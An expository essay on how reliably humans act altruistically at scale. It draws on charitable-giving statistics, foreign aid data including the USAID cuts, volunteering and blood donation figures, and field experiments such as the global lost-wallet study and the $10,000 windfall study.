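# How Reliably Humans Act Altruistically at Scale

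## What counts as reliable altruism and how it can be measured

Altruism is acting to benefit someone else while accepting some loss or risk to oneself. Nearly everyone does it for a child or a friend, and some people do it for strangers at great risk. It is harder to say whether people do it dependably when the beneficiaries are numerous, far away, powerless or not human. The evidence is spread across several disciplines. Economists study household budgets and run experiments with real money, while historians study the archives of genocides and of Atlantic slavery. The evidence also includes how people treat farmed animals.

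The question has become topical because some writers use the record of human altruism to ask whether human values deserve more trust than those of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of posts on an online forum about doing good effectively, Barnett called the preference for human values "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective".

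### Motive and conduct

Philosophers mostly use "altruism" for a motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry, a person behaves altruistically when she wants to benefit someone else for that person's sake. A broader use covers any behaviour that benefits others, regardless of motive, such as a mother bear defending her cubs.

People also act from mixed motives. In the entry's example, a driver slows down where children are playing because she cares about them and also because she doesn't want to be charged with reckless driving. Her caution is altruistic in what the entry calls the weak sense, even if she has plenty of time and loses nothing by slowing down. To be altruistic in the strong sense, she must believe that she is giving something up. The strong sense matters more for judging reliability, since kindness that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence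 of what a person would sacrifice. The driver is also avoiding harm to the children rather than making them better off. A good deal of the historical record concerns this kind of restraint, such as a man declining to shoot.

Motives matter even when the outcome is the same, because they help predict what people will do next. Someone who helps for reputation will probably stop when nobody is looking. Psychological egoists hold that all human action ultimately serves the agent's own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that, if they are right, the only way to get people to help others is to give them a selfish reason, and political institutions have to supply one. Experiments have cast doubt on egoism but have not settled the dispute. Historical records seldom establish why people acted, so it makes sense to establish what they did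 first and to treat motive as a separate question, for cases where letters, testimony or a well-designed experiment provide evidence of it.

### Whom people help

Most everyday helping is partial, meaning that it goes to family, friends, neighbours and members of the helper's own group. Impartial altruism does not favour any of these, or the helper's own species. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as helping others regardless of proximity or group membership. Law and colleagues looked for people who practise it, and their subjects included 65 people who had each given an organ to a stranger. Compared with ordinary adults, these donors scored higher on group loyalty on one questionnaire and lower on another, so a person can probably be impartial in a large decision and still be a loyal friend. Many people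 also favour those close to them on principle. Law and colleagues cite research in which people judged it morally wrong to help distant strangers at the expense of someone closer.

People vary widely in how much they favour those close to them. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries, conducted through the Gallup World Poll. Respondents imagined they had earned $1,000 and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background, depending on the version. In another question, they divided the money between a compatriot and a stranger from anywhere in the world. About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the stranger a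 fifth or less across the questions. The stranger's average share ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, and people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less even-handed.

Since respondents could keep none of the money, the question isolates partiality from generosity. A miser could split the $1,000 down the middle.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts as mattering. The philosopher Peter Singer originally treated each being as either inside or outside it, but psychologists now tend to treat it as a matter of degree. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) asked Americans recruited online to place 30 kinds of entity in one of four zones, from an inner circle of strong personal obligation (3 points) to a region outside moral concern (0 points). Family and friends averaged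 2.90, and out-groups, such as foreigners and supporters of the opposing political party, averaged 1.54. On average, respondents placed animals inside the circle but gave them little weight. A group of animals that included cows averaged 1.30, and one that included chickens and fish averaged 1.16, not far above plants at 1.05. Murderers, terrorists and child molesters came last.

### What reliability means

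Reliability is the extent to which helpful or harmless conduct persists across different people, sacrifices, situations and beneficiaries. Studying more people shows how common the conduct is, and increasing the sacrifice it requires shows how much they will give up. The situation might change because a superior gives an order or because nobody else in a crowd is acting. Changing the beneficiary shows whether the conduct extends to those further out in the moral circle.

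*Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher John Doris's distinction between stable and consistent traits. A trait is stable if a person shows it repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if they also show it in situations that make doing so much easier or harder. Doris accepts that many people have stable traits but doubts that many have consistent ones. For example, a man's family could not infer from twenty years of gentleness at home what he would do if he were handed a rifle and ordered to shoot someone.

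How often people help can vary widely with the situation. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had participants hear a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The implications for character are still disputed, and some philosophers object that a staged emergency in a laboratory is a poor guide to real ones. But an estimate based only on the people who were alone would have badly overstated how dependable such help is.

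Philip Pettit, another philosopher, builds a theory of friendship, honesty and respect on a similar thought. According to Hurley's review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit thinks that people value in an honest friend a disposition "resilient enough to survive situational shifts". Suppose two people both tell the truth today, one from honesty and the other because it happens to benefit them. They have performed the same act, but the second could deceive the listener whenever the incentives change. Hurley objects that friendship must involve more than resilience, because a stranger conditioned to do someone favours in every circumstance would not thereby become a friend. That seems right about friendship, but the objection matters less where the people at risk are strangers who mainly need to be safe from harm.

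### Two towns

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents. In one year, 990 of them harm nobody, and the other 10 each kill ten people in nearby villages. A visitor could correctly report that most people in the town are decent, and the villagers, who have lost 100 people, could correctly say that people from the town do enormous harm. A researcher who interviewed 100 residents chosen at random would miss all ten killers about one time in three.

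The participation rate is the share of people with the opportunity to help or harm who did so. Suppose ten men in a town of 1,000 kill 100 people. If all 1,000 residents could have joined the killing, the participation rate is 1%. If a militia leader approached only those ten men and all of them agreed, the rate is 100%, and we don't know what the other 990 residents would have done if asked. If the leader approached twenty and ten refused, the rate is 50%. The death toll is 100 in each case. Much of the argument over historical atrocities is about how many people had the opportunity to take part.

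In a second town of 1,000, nobody has ever been violent, but 990 residents buy a cheap product whose manufacture poisons the people who make it. Each buyer's purchases over a year account for a tenth of a death. That comes to 99 deaths, almost the same number as in the first town, but 990 residents contribute to them instead of 10. No court would recognise any of the buyers as having killed someone. Locking up ten people would end the killing in the first town, but persuading ten buyers to stop would save only one life in the second, so the second town needs a different product, a different price or a law.

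The share of bystanders who help can also differ from the share of victims who receive help. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents. On average, 3.76 of the about 16 people present intervened, so roughly three in four bystanders gave no help.

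### Kinds of evidence

Spending records show that money was actually spent, but they are less informative about where it went and why. A household budget may put a gift to the family's own congregation in the same category as a gift to famine relief. Taxes that fund aid to the poor may reflect what a taxpayer wants, or only what the law requires. Household budgets also don't record the harm done in producing what the household bought.

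In a field experiment, researchers set up a real choice in ordinary life and vary one feature at a time, often without people knowing they are being studied. Field experiments give the best evidence on how behavior changes with the situation and with what people have to give up. However, the stakes are usually modest, and the choice is usually over in minutes. Researchers also cannot ethically test whether people would take part in something like a massacre by giving them a real opportunity to do so.

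Evidence of how people behaved during mass killings comes only from courts and archives, and both are selective. Defendants have an incentive to say they had no choice, and many of the witnesses who might contradict them are dead. Prosecutors pursue only some suspects. A man who quietly avoided taking part in a killing may have left no trace in the files, and nor may a family who tried to hide someone and failed. Counts of perpetrators and rescuers are therefore both uncertain, and the errors may not cancel out.

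Votes show what people are willing to impose on everyone, themselves included. A single ballot hardly ever decides the result, so voting generously involves almost no sacrifice, even if the resulting law later requires a large one. Those with the most at stake have often had no vote, including enslaved people in the past and foreigners and animals today.

Surveys can cover the whole world and include questions about beings the respondent will never meet, but respondents can give generous answers without sacrificing anything. The $1,000 in the Gallup question, for example, was hypothetical. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who split it more evenly were also more likely to report having recently helped a stranger, which offers only some reassurance because the helping was self-reported too. Crimston and colleagues tested whether people inflate their moral circles to look good and found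 only a mild tendency. Their respondents with wider circles also said they were more willing to die to save others in a scenario with an evil dictator, but no one can check whether they would.

### What choices reveal

People can claim values they don't act on, so economists' standard approach is to ignore what people say and infer what they value from what they choose or pay for. Values inferred this way are called revealed preferences. Hausman (2012), a philosopher who rejects the approach, describes it as the view that preferences are simply the ranking implicit in people's choices. By this standard, someone who deplores the treatment of farm animals but buys the cheapest chicken has revealed that they care more about the price.

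That inference is sometimes unjustified. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would rationalise a person's actions from those that represent the person's actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose consequences arrive at different times. The paper is about people's own interests, but several of these conditions can also separate people's choices from their moral values. A shopper buying chicken, for example, takes what is on the shelf, knows the product through its advertising, and has probably never been inside the shed where the chicken lived.

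Another gap between what people value and what they give would remain even with better information. Suppose 1,000 households each care a little about hunger abroad, and each values every dollar of relief at one cent, no matter who pays. A household that gives $100 gets only $1 worth of satisfaction from it, so none gives. But a $100 tax on every household would raise $100,000, which each household would value at $1,000, so all of them would vote for it. An economist who saw only their donation records would conclude that they do not care about hunger. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons. Its examples include poverty relief in distant countries and an end to factory farming. People tend to underfund such goods because each would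 rather have others pay.

This argument could be used to credit people with any amount of hidden benevolence, but it can be tested. If free-riding is all that holds people back, they should support collective measures that bind everyone. Where they vote those down as well, free-riding can't be the whole explanation. Forethought also concedes that present behaviour fits a simpler model, in which people set aside a fixed share of their resources for moral purposes whatever the price. Coordination would not make such people spend more.

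### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a charity appeal and to a massacre:

1. Who was affected, and how many of them were there?
2. What would decent conduct have cost?
3. Who had a real choice?
4. What share of those people acted well?
5. What was the total effect?

Any measure of what people risk or give up to act altruistically must account for what they believed at the time. A policeman who wrongly thinks he will be shot for refusing faces a different decision from one who knows he will only be teased, even if the real penalty is the same for both. People also have different degrees of choice. Someone born into a society that takes slavery for granted can still refuse to own slaves, but first has to realize that owning them is a choice.

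Measuring the total effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A recruit who refuses to shoot may save nobody if the man beside him takes his place, but he still counts among those who acted well. Conversely, a legislator who cares nothing for the victims may cast the vote that frees them.

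## What households and governments spend on strangers

The average U.S. household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). It spent $27,790 on housing, $4,084 on entertainment, and $2,237, or 2.7% of the total, on what the Bureau calls "cash contributions."

The 3.1% budget figure that Barnett cites, which matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2023, covers much more than Americans' gifts to charity. The Bureau's *Glossary* defines the category as cash that goes to people or organisations outside the household. That includes alimony, child support and the upkeep of students living away from home, as well as donations to religious, educational, charitable and political organisations. The interviewers' list in the Bureau's *Section 19* also includes birthday money, wedding money, and cash for street musicians and homeless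 people. The category therefore combines court-ordered child support with gifts such as $20 handed to a man sleeping in a doorway.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' breakdown of the category for 2016, 36% of the money went to religious organisations and 19% to charities. Another 19% went on miscellaneous cash gifts, 11% on child support, and about 5% each on alimony and on college students.

American households gave an average of $781 to churches and other religious organisations and $322 to charities and other organisations in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The New Year and household spending* (2026). The combined $1,103 was just under half of their cash contributions that year and 1.4% of their spending. They spent an average of $643 on alcohol, about twice what they gave to secular charities.

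Meyers, Paulin and Thiel found in the Bureau's annual report that charitable donations fell 27.6% from 2023 to 2024. Average donations were $160 in 2010 and $500 in 2021. A few very large gifts can move the average, so some caution is needed with a single year's figure, but religious and charitable gifts together have stayed below 2% of spending in recent years.

### Why the national total is so much larger

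The best-known estimate of American giving comes from Indiana University's school of philanthropy, which prepares it for the Giving USA Foundation. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the total at about 2% of GDP. Living individuals gave $394.2 billion, or 64%. Foundations gave 19%, bequests made up 10%, and companies gave 7%.

The household survey implies far less giving, about $150 billion in 2024 (135.76 million households at $1,103 each). Giving USA's figure for 2025 and its growth rate of 4.1% imply that individuals gave about $379 billion in 2024, so the survey total is only about 40% of Giving USA's. Even counting all cash contributions as charity, including alimony and wedding money, the survey total for 2025 would be $309 billion, still $85 billion less than Giving USA's figure.

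Much of the gap probably lies at the top of the income distribution. MacKenzie Scott, formerly married to Amazon's founder, gave away $6.65 billion in 2025, according to KBSI's *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026). That is $48 per American household, and a survey of a few thousand homes is very unlikely to include hers. The rich are also harder to interview. Sabelhaus, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is the Consumer Expenditure Survey Representative by Income?*, matched sampled households to the average income of their postal district. About 74% of all sampled households took part, compared with 65% in the richest 1% of districts.

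People also forget or understate what they spend. Sabelhaus and colleagues report that the survey captured about 78% of comparable spending in the national accounts, so it undercounts other spending as well as charity. Some of the difference arises because Giving USA includes donated goods and property, while the survey mainly covers money.

Giving USA's estimate also has weaknesses. It rests mostly on statistical models of tax and economic data, and the researchers revise it for two or three years as final tax records come in. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) notes that tax data generally capture only the gifts of people who claim a deduction, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

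Still, the two sources are closer when giving is measured as a share of income. The survey's $1,103 is 1.1% of average pretax income. Individual giving in the national estimate is 1.7% of disposable income, according to *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026), a bulletin from the charity evaluator Give.org. Americans as a whole give between one and two cents of each dollar they earn, and the typical household probably gives closer to one.

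### Who receives it

Most of this money goes to causes close to the giver. Religion received $151.6 billion in 2025, or 23% of the total, according to Giving USA. Congregations run food banks and overseas missions, but they also pay for buildings and ministers that serve the donors themselves. Education received 14%, mostly for colleges and universities. Another 12% went to grantmaking foundations and had not yet reached anyone in need.

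International affairs received $33 billion, about 5%, and environmental and animal causes together received $24.6 billion, about 4%. The second category includes wilderness, zoos and pet shelters, so less than that went to helping farmed animals. The international figure, which includes gifts from foundations and companies, equals $239 per American household, well under half of what the average household spent on alcohol.

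These proportions fit the moral circles that Crimston and colleagues measured, where foreigners counted for about half as much as family and animals for less. But the money is more lopsided than the survey answers. A donor who gives a foreigner half the weight of a relative may still give him less than half as much money, because the donor may think that somebody else will help or that the gift won't arrive. The Give.org bulletin has some evidence that donors expect others to help. Among people with household incomes above $70,000 who had stopped giving, 59% agreed that others with significantly more money should give instead.

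### The very rich

The 400 richest Americans have given away at least $366 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.4% of their wealth, according to Forbes' annual estimate, reported in its Bosnian edition in *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026). More than 40% of them have given less than 1%, and Forbes estimates that 45 have given nothing or almost nothing. Over the twelve months before the estimate, the group's wealth grew by $1.4 trillion and its lifetime giving by $47 billion.

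Forbes scores each person on its list of 400 by dividing their lifetime gifts by the sum of those gifts and their current wealth. An ordinary household can outscore most of the list on this formula. A couple who gave $1,103 a year for forty years and ended up with $500,000 would have given $44,120 and would score 8%, while almost four in five of the 400 scored below 5%. Few billionaires would feel the loss of a billion dollars as much as the couple would feel the loss of $1,103.

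Forbes bases its scores only on money that has left a foundation for a working charity, so they exclude pledges. It also cannot trace all private gifts. Forbes found that giving varied widely. The investor George Soros has given away $24.2 billion, or 74% of his fortune, and Warren Buffett has given $72.6 billion, or 33.5%, and neither man's giving could have been predicted from his wealth alone.

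Buffett and Bill Gates founded the Giving Pledge in 2010, and its signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. *Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies' Charity Reform Initiative, followed up the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half their wealth. Of 22 signers who had died, including some who joined later, 8 had met the pledge. The Institute, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on wealth, calls the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable", but that judgment is premature for living signers, who can still meet the pledge through their wills.

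Wills are an unreliable source of donations, though. In *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy* (2018), Steuerle, Bourne and colleagues matched the estate-tax returns of wealthy Americans who died in 2007 to their earlier income-tax returns. Nearly all had given to charity while alive, but most left nothing to charity when they died. Those who did usually left many times what they had given in their last few years, even though giving earlier would almost always have saved them tax.

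A billionaire whose investments return 10% a year can give away 5% of the fortune every year and still grow richer. The 32 original signers of the Giving Pledge who were still billionaires had become 283% wealthier since signing. About 80% of what the original signers had given, some $164 billion, had gone to private foundations, which can hold the money for decades.

### Does giving rise with wealth?

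Richer people give more dollars. Whether they give a larger share is harder to say, because the answer depends on what it is a share of. The Bureau's figures for 2016 allow a comparison across fifths of the income distribution:

| Households by income | Average pretax income | Gifts to religious bodies and charities | Share of income | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $11,389 | $319 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
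| Second fifth | $28,976 | $581 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Third fifth | $50,563 | $662 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Fourth fifth | $84,173 | $937 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Highest fifth | $198,674 | $3,227 | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The poorest households gave the largest share of their income, but they spent more than twice their reported income that year. Many were probably retired people living on savings, for whom a year's income is a poor measure of means. As a share of spending, giving is flat across the bottom four fifths and doubles at the top, though that doubling is also doubtful. FRED's *Expenditures*, a series from the Federal Reserve's economic database, shows average cash contributions from households earning $200,000 or more rising from $7,597 in 2015 to $10,901 in 2016, then falling back to $7,649. A handful of unusually large donors in the 2016 sample could have caused the increase. The safest reading is that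 most Americans give a fairly constant share across a wide range of incomes.

Americans have not given a larger share of their income as the country has grown richer. Individual giving peaked at 2.4% of disposable income in 2000 and 2005 and had fallen to 1.7% by 2025. Part of the decline comes from religious giving, which made up 62% of all donations in 1984, according to The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA* (2026), and has barely grown in real terms since 2005. The Indiana school's household panel also found that the share of American households giving to charity fell from 66% in 2000 to just under 50% in 2018.

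Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. Fortune (2026), citing the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, reports that Americans gave 1.22% of their income to charity in 2021 and Canadians gave 0.55%. Yet the typical Canadian adult has about twice the wealth of the typical American adult. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report* (2025), which draws on surveys in 101 countries, found that people in Africa gave 1.54% of their income on average and people in Europe gave 0.64%. These figures are self-reported and include money given directly to people in need, which matters more where the state provides little. Europeans may reasonably feel that their taxes already pay for services such as hospitals.

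These spending patterns resemble Forethought's simpler model, in which people set aside a fixed share of their resources for moral purposes. If that model is right, a society ten times richer would give ten times as much and spend ten times as much on itself.

### Foreign aid

Free-riding could excuse low private giving. Foreign aid puts that excuse to the test, because a government can make everyone pay.

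In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Preliminary figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) show that the main donor governments gave $212.1 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of their combined income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target. The United States gave the most, $63.3 billion, but this was only 0.22% of its income. Donors gave about 0.5% in the early 1960s, when they were far poorer.

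Some government aid is only loosely altruistic. Donor governments spent $27.8 billion of the 2024 total on refugees inside their own borders. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alesina and Dollar found that a country's colonial past and UN votes explained as much about the aid it received as its poverty or policies did. A government that funds a vaccination programme to win a vote still gets children vaccinated, but it may stop when it no longer needs the vote.

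The clearest success is the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush launched in 2003 to pay for HIV treatment and prevention, mainly in Africa. By late 2024 it was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people. The State Department credits it with saving about 26 million lives, an estimate based on modelling what would have happened without it. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012) provides a more direct check by comparing adult deaths in nine countries where PEPFAR concentrated its early work with those in 18 other African countries. After adjustment, the odds of an adult dying between 2004 and 2008 were about 16% lower in the PEPFAR countries, which implied that the program had averted about 740,000 deaths.

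In 2024 the programme cost about $6.5 billion, including the American contribution to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. That is less than $50 per American household, spent on people whom almost none of those households would ever meet. The programme lasted more than twenty years under presidents of both parties, which is about as reliable as altruism towards distant strangers has been on this scale.

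In January 2025, the Trump administration froze nearly all foreign aid. In March it announced it was cancelling 83% of the US Agency for International Development's (USAID) programmes, and in July it closed the agency and moved what remained to the State Department. Officials exempted some HIV treatment from the freeze, and Congress later rejected a proposed $400 million cut to PEPFAR, but clinics had already lost staff and supplies. Britain, France and Germany were also reducing their aid. In June 2025 the OECD projected that total aid would fall by 9 to 17% that year and could fall further in 2026.

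Cavalcanti and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2025, compared mortality in 133 countries that received different amounts of USAID money between 2001 and 2021. They projected that the cuts to USAID, if they lasted, would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. The range covers statistical error within the model, but not the possibility that aid went to countries whose health was improving for other reasons, or that other donors and local governments would replace part of the lost funding.

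Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, used a different method in *How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?* (2025). They divided US spending on each kind of programme by the estimated cost of saving a life that way. They estimated that all US aid together saved about 3.3 million lives a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million. This is not an estimate of deaths from the cuts, which ended only part of the aid. Two very different methods both produced figures in the millions, which is good reason to think the harm is very large, but the toll by 2030 could still be 3 million or 15 million. Counting the deaths will also be difficult, because the cuts ended American funding for the household surveys that many poor countries use to measure mortality.

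Private donors responded by giving more. CARE, an international relief charity, had its best fundraising year ever, mostly thanks to individuals, KBSI reports. American giving to international causes as a whole rose by 4.1% in 2025, or about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of the more than $35 billion that USAID had managed in 2024.

### What voters think they are paying

Most Americans greatly overestimate how much foreign aid their government gives. In an early 2025 poll by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, the average guess was 26% of the federal budget, while the true figure is about 1%. The share of respondents who said the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% after they heard the true figure. In a 2010 survey by WorldPublicOpinion.org, the median American thought that aid took 25% of the budget and that 10% would be about right, which is still about ten times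 the actual share.

Few people have a feel for what 10% of a federal budget means, so someone who names a low-sounding number may only mean that they want less spent on aid. A third of the KFF respondents still thought 1% was too much. British voters were asked about a specific cut in 2020, when the government proposed reducing aid from 0.7% of national income to 0.5%. About two-thirds supported it in a YouGov poll. The government has since announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence.

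Ignorance and free-riding therefore explain some of the stinginess but leave much of it unexplained. Many people still want less aid even when they know roughly what it costs and would have to pay only if everyone else did too.

### Taxes, time and blood

Donations and aid measure only part of what people do for others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion piece *Giving USA Misses the Boat on the True State of Generosity* argues that Giving USA's national estimate ignores the time and informal help that people with little money give each other. Giving USA also does not track crowdfunding for individuals, and the donations "to individuals" that it does count are mostly free medicines from drug companies.

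Taxes are by far the largest omission. Governments in OECD countries spend around a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care, benefits and other social programmes, and voters keep electing governments that do so. A childless taxpayer in Ohio gives up some of her income to help pay for a stranger's insulin. But she expects to be old or ill herself one day, so much of this spending is insurance. It also goes mainly to people in the same country. Rich countries devote roughly sixty times as large a share of their income to domestic social programmes as to foreign aid.

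People also do a great deal of unpaid care. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people around the world do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and domestic work a day, and that women do about three-quarters of it. Nearly all of this work is for people's own households and relatives. It shows that people can keep up very demanding help for years, but mainly for those they were already most expected to help.

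The US Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, found that 28% of Americans aged 16 and over volunteered through an organisation in the year to September 2023. They gave almost 5 billion hours, worth about $167 billion. Adding this to the money Americans give would raise their total giving from 2% of GDP to roughly 2.5%. The hours average about 22 minutes a week for each person aged 16 and over, and a fair part of that time goes to the volunteers' own churches and their children's schools. More than half of Americans also said they had helped their neighbours informally, for instance by running errands or watching a child.

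Blood donation is perhaps the purest case of giving to strangers, since donors cannot choose who receives their blood and will almost never find out. According to the American Red Cross, only about 3% of people who are eligible by age give blood in a year, yet they supply most of what American hospitals need. Giving blood takes about an hour, somebody else organises it, and the body replaces what was lost within weeks. The World Health Organization reports 31.5 donations per 1,000 people in rich countries and 5 in poor ones, though much of that difference must come from having clinics, refrigeration and staff.

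## Experiments with lost wallets and $10,000 gifts

A household's accounts combine hundreds of choices that people made for different reasons. A field experiment can isolate a single choice.

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They took the wallets to banks, hotels, post offices, cultural venues such as museums, and public offices such as police stations. At the counter, each assistant said they had found the wallet on the street around the corner and asked an employee to take care of it, then hurried off without leaving contact details.

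The wallets were transparent card cases, so employees could see the contents without opening them. Each contained three identical business cards with a fictitious man's name and email address, a grocery list in the local language and, in all but one version, a key. Some also contained $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for prices in each country. The researchers waited up to 100 days for someone to email the owner.

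Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with $13.45. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries, and the rate did not fall by a statistically significant amount in any country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Across those three countries, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

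Cohn and colleagues tested several selfish explanations for why employees were more likely to return wallets with more money in them. If employees had feared punishment, this effect should have been larger where there were security cameras or other people watching, or in American states with stricter lost-property laws, but it wasn't. Employees also weren't keeping the cash, since more than 98% of it was still there when the researchers collected some of the reported wallets. In separate surveys, people did not expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

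### Concern for the owner and fear of feeling like a thief

In the same three countries, the researchers also handed in some wallets that had $13.45 but no key. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it had a key. A key is valuable to its owner but worthless to the employee, so the difference is good evidence that some employees cared about the owner.

Concern for the owner can't explain why money increased reporting, though, as a simplified version of the researchers' model shows. Suppose an employee values each dollar the owner loses at *a* dollars of her own, and keeping a stranger's dollar makes her feel as bad as a fine of *t* dollars would. If the key is worth *k* to the owner, the wallet contains *m* dollars, and writing an email is as unpleasant as losing *e* dollars, she reports the wallet when

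*a*(*k* + *m*) + *tm* > *m* + *e*

Adding money makes her more likely to report it only if *a* + *t* is greater than 1. Most people care less about a stranger's money than about their own, so *a* is less than 1. Altruism alone would then make her less likely to report a fuller wallet, so she must have some other motive.

Cohn and colleagues think this motive is an aversion to seeing oneself as a thief. In their surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money, while the key made no reliable difference. This is weaker evidence than the key experiment, because respondents only imagined receiving a wallet. Money may also affect whether people suspect a scam. *Randomized studies in China* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in an online experiment were more likely to do so when the wallet contained no money than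 when it contained a lot.

If Cohn and colleagues are right, the effect of money is better evidence of people's reluctance to harm strangers than of their willingness to help them. Someone who returns $94 to avoid feeling like a thief could ignore a famine appeal without that discomfort.

The researchers asked 299 people to predict the American reporting rates and offered a bonus for accuracy. Only 18% correctly expected honesty to rise with the amount of money. The group's average predictions were 73% for wallets with no money, 65% for those with $13.45 and 55% for those with $94.15. A group of 279 leading academic economists did slightly better, with average predictions of 69%, 69% and 66%. Both groups were too cynical about the effect of money but too optimistic about wallets with no money, of which Americans reported only 39%, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *People are surprisingly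 honest about returning lost wallets*.

### Emails are not wallets

The average reporting rate ranged from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland. But Cohn and colleagues counted only emails, so they recorded no response from a museum attendant who behaved honestly by putting the wallet in a drawer and waiting for the owner to come back.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and measured both email responses and whether the wallets could be recovered. They received emails at about the same rate as Cohn and colleagues, but honesty was significantly higher when measured by wallet recovery. They suspect that people in more collectivist cultures tend to keep a wallet safe rather than contact its owner. In the original data, email rates were lower in more collectivist countries, and in the Chinese replication, wallets were more likely to be recovered in more collectivist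 provinces.

Email is also an unusual way to contact people in China, where few ordinary citizens use it much. Hung and colleagues handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a QR code that let the finder contact the owner through the messaging app WeChat. People reported 59.3% of them, compared with 7% of the moneyless wallets in China in the original study. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, partly because many of their wallets carried messages encouraging people to report them. Even so, the two Chinese studies make the original ranking of countries a poor guide to which populations are most honest.

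The effect of money within each country is harder to dismiss, because the wallets included the owner's email address whether or not they contained cash. The effect could still partly reflect effort, since an employee might keep every wallet safe but only bother to email the owners of those with money.

Another criticism is that employees at a counter may act differently from people who find a wallet on an empty street. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that the employees had just watched someone else choose not to keep the wallet, which may have prompted them to be honest too. It contrasts this with a 1948 experiment in which researchers left addressed envelopes on the street. Most people who found one posted it, but they were more likely to open it if it seemed to contain money. Handling lost property may also be part of a receptionist's job. And the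 owner always appeared to be a local man, so the results don't show how employees would have treated a foreigner's wallet.

### Ten thousand dollars and three months to spend it

Gaining $94 would change few people's lives in rich countries. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) reports what 200 people did after a wealthy couple gave them $10,000 each.

TED, the conference organisation, recruited the participants on Twitter during the pandemic. Its head, Chris Anderson, recalled in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024) that he invited people to join an experiment that could be stressful or even life-changing. He did not mention money, and some of those who were later offered it thought it was a scam. Pinker writes in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* that the organisers looked for English speakers and screened out people whom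 a windfall might put in danger. They chose 200 of the remaining 300 at random to receive the money, and paid the others small fees to complete the same surveys.

The participants lived in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. Big Think reports that the gift equaled about 10% of a year's income for those in the four richer countries and about 125% for those in the three poorer ones. They had to spend all of it within three months, could not save or invest any, and had to tell the researchers what they bought.

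On average, recipients of the $10,000 gifts spent over $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the study, told TED that the definition of benefiting others was broad enough to include taking friends out to dinner. It also included things the buyer enjoyed, such as a shared holiday. Most of the other $4,700 or so probably went to family and friends. Gopnik (2023), in *The Instinct to Share Our Good Fortune*, puts the share that went to strangers at around 20%. One Indonesian participant gave $1,500 to the family of a friend who had died, while a Canadian gave $1,200 to an organisation that trains marginalised people for construction work.

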